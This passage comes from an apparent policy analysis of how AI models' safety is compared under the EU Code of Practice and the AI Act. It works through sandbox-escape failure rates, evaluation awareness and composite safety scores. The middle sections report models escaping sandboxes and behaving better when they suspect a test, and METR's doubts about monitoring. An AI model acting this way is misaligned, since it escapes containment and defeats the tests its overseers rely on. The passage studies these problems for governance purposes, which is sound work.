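The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. But it doesn't have to publish a summary, so outsiders may never see the justification. The exemption from publishing a summary also doesn't mention individual risks, so it's unclear whether a model must have the status for all of them. The exemption from six-monthly updates does require this, and requiring it here too would make most sense.

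The Code names four systemic risks that every developer must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers may identify others. Because models are compared separately for each risk, a model can get an exemption on biology and still undergo full scrutiny on cyberattacks. Separate comparisons also make the status easier to obtain, because one model more often dominates another on a few benchmarks for one risk than on the benchmarks for all of them. A developer could use a different reference model for each risk.

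Four separate comparisons can miss risks that combine. For example, a model that resists human control is more dangerous if it is good at breaking into computers, so an increase in cyber skill matters for both risks. The condition about known differences should cover such cases, but only if the developer thinks of the connection.

For these comparisons, the Code counts each version of a model separately, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would need one each.

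### Can small increases accumulate?

Small permitted increases can add up when each new model becomes the reference for the next. With a margin of one point, ten new models in a row could raise a benchmark score from 40 to 50.

The Code largely prevents this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. A model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it. If every new model must be compared with the original model, none can score more than 41.

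This depends on what "completed" means. The exemption from outside evaluation is part of the assessment rules, so a developer might argue that its exempted model completed everything the rules required. The Code nowhere states that a "similarly safe or safer" model cannot be a reference model. But its wording elsewhere suggests that an assessment with skipped parts is not a full one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the "full systemic risk assessment" that it had skipped.

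Even if a developer fully assesses every model, scores can rise by a point each time. That is less worrying, because the developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable in itself, not whether it has grown since the last model. The increases can continue only until the risk reaches the developer's limit. The weak point is that each developer sets and justifies its own limit.

The Code has another gap in that models from before July 2025 can be reference models without any assessment under it. These models are now much weaker than the leading ones, so the gap mostly helps developers of smaller models.

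### Two other comparisons in European law

The Code's second comparison concerns security against theft. A model is exempt from the security rules if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The idea is that nobody needs to steal what a better downloadable model already provides. This reasoning works only if the downloadable model is better at everything a thief might want, so "inferior" should mean that the downloadable model dominates the exempted one. If it meant worse on average, a model could be exempt even if it had a dangerous skill beyond that of every downloadable model. The rule also requires one downloadable model to be better, so a model that is worse than one only at biology and worse than another only at hacking would still need protection, even though a thief could download both.

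Under the AI Act, which models can pose systemic risk depends on a comparison with other models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. The definition doesn't state whether a model must match them on every capability, on at least one, or overall.

If a model had to match the most advanced models on every capability, no model might qualify, because when two leading models are incomparable, each is worse than the other at something. The more cautious reading requires a match on only one capability, so a model that equals the leaders at biology and does poorly at everything else would qualify. An overall comparison requires weights that the Act doesn't supply. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities. This rule gives a definite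 answer, but it measures only the training.

This definition gets harder to meet as the leading models improve. A model that matched them in 2025 may fall far behind by 2027 and no longer meet the definition, though it can do the same harm as before. A safe reference model, by contrast, is a particular model that someone has assessed, so a comparison with it has a fixed baseline.

### Is Mythos 5.2 safer than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5?

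Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are practically tied on staying inside the sandbox. If their true failure rates were 3.1% and 3.3%, a researcher would need about 96,000 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A few dozen scenarios are enough to distinguish either model from Mythos 5, which has a failure rate of 39%.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the newer model may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

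cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to another of Anthropic's measurements. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice by the model. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction.

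Suppose that the same percentages applied to the sandbox scenarios, and that neither model misbehaved when it was acting as if in a test. All of Mythos 5.2's misbehaviour would then come from the other 57% of scenarios, where its rate would be 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%. Opus 5.5's rate in its other 64% would be 3.3/0.64, or 5.2%, which would reverse the order of the two models. These assumptions are extreme and the percentages come from different tests, but the sandbox results are too close to rank the models without knowing the effect of suspicion.

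The comparison with Mythos 5 is more robust. For suspicion alone to explain a fall from 39% to 3.1%, it would have to prevent misbehaviour in about 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have occurred. Anthropic's figure of 43% is far too low for that. AISI's 96% is high enough, but a model that considers whether a situation is a test may not change its behaviour as a result. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real. A direct check would vary how realistic the scenarios look and measure whether misbehaviour rises as suspicion falls.

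AISI's test of Mythos 5, which used a real internet connection, would also be a useful comparison. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. To compare models this way, someone would have to run Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the same challenge with the same access, but this time with real people and organisations out of reach.

Mythos 5.2 can therefore reasonably be called safer than Mythos 5 in one important propensity. These results don't establish that it is safer than Opus 5.5 in any way, and it has more dangerous skills than either model.

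### Low risk because of low capability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe, because it wouldn't try, or because someone would stop it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses all three arguments to address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

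METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

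If METR is right, the low rating doesn't automatically carry over to newer models. A safety argument based on limited capability weakens with every gain in capability, even if the model's behaviour stays the same or improves a little. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though it thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic still rates the risk of misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But the rating now covers a more capable model, so it needs either new evidence that the model's capabilities are still limited enough to keep the risk low or stronger evidence about its behaviour and safeguards.

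Such labels are also too coarse to rank models. Anthropic rates the risk as low for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but that doesn't mean they are equally safe. A label reflects both how dangerous a model is and how much its developer knows about it, so it can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic moved its assessment from "very low" to "low" with Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

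### Composite safety scores

Developers also combine many safety tests into one result. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit runs Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model up to September and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a more mixed comparison with its predecessor, Opus 5. The new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons and at least as well in every test of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. It did worse in long conversations about surveillance and about influence operations, and gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests, mainly ones about illegal drugs. As an agent, it helped with legitimate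 security tasks most often of all the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 are therefore incomparable on this list, even though Opus 5.5 leads on the audit. Someone most afraid of biological weapons would choose Opus 5.5, while someone most afraid of mass surveillance might choose Opus 5. A composite score that averages over scenarios gives more weight to the kinds with more scenarios, so adding scenarios about surveillance could reduce Opus 5.5's lead even if neither model changed.

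A composite score can depend heavily on how its criteria are weighted and scaled, as published figures for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 show. Suppose the score combines only the share of sandbox scenarios without misbehaviour and the share of transcripts in which suspicion of being tested did not affect the model's choices. Mythos 5.2 has 96.9% and 57% on these criteria, and Opus 5.5 has 96.7% and 64%. With equal weights, Opus 5.5 leads by 80.4 to 77.0. Mythos 5.2 leads only if the sandbox criterion gets more than 97% of the weight. That threshold would change if the score compared sandbox failure rates by their ratio instead of their difference.

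An average also lets good results in one area offset bad ones in another. This is reasonable for small harms of similar size, but fairer answers about politics don't make a model less dangerous in biology. For severe risks, it makes more sense to limit each one separately, as the acceptance criteria in the EU's Code do.

Another problem is that many safety benchmarks partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

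A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores rise with general capability. A hospital that wants fewer errors has no reason to care whether they fell because of safety research or because the model knows more medicine. But the cause matters when judging whether a developer's safety work is effective, which should be done by comparing models of similar capability. It also matters for dangerous skills, because the general progress that raises a model's accuracy score can make the model more useful to an attacker. Some safety measures don't improve with capability, as the high guessing rate of GPT-6.2 Astra shows.
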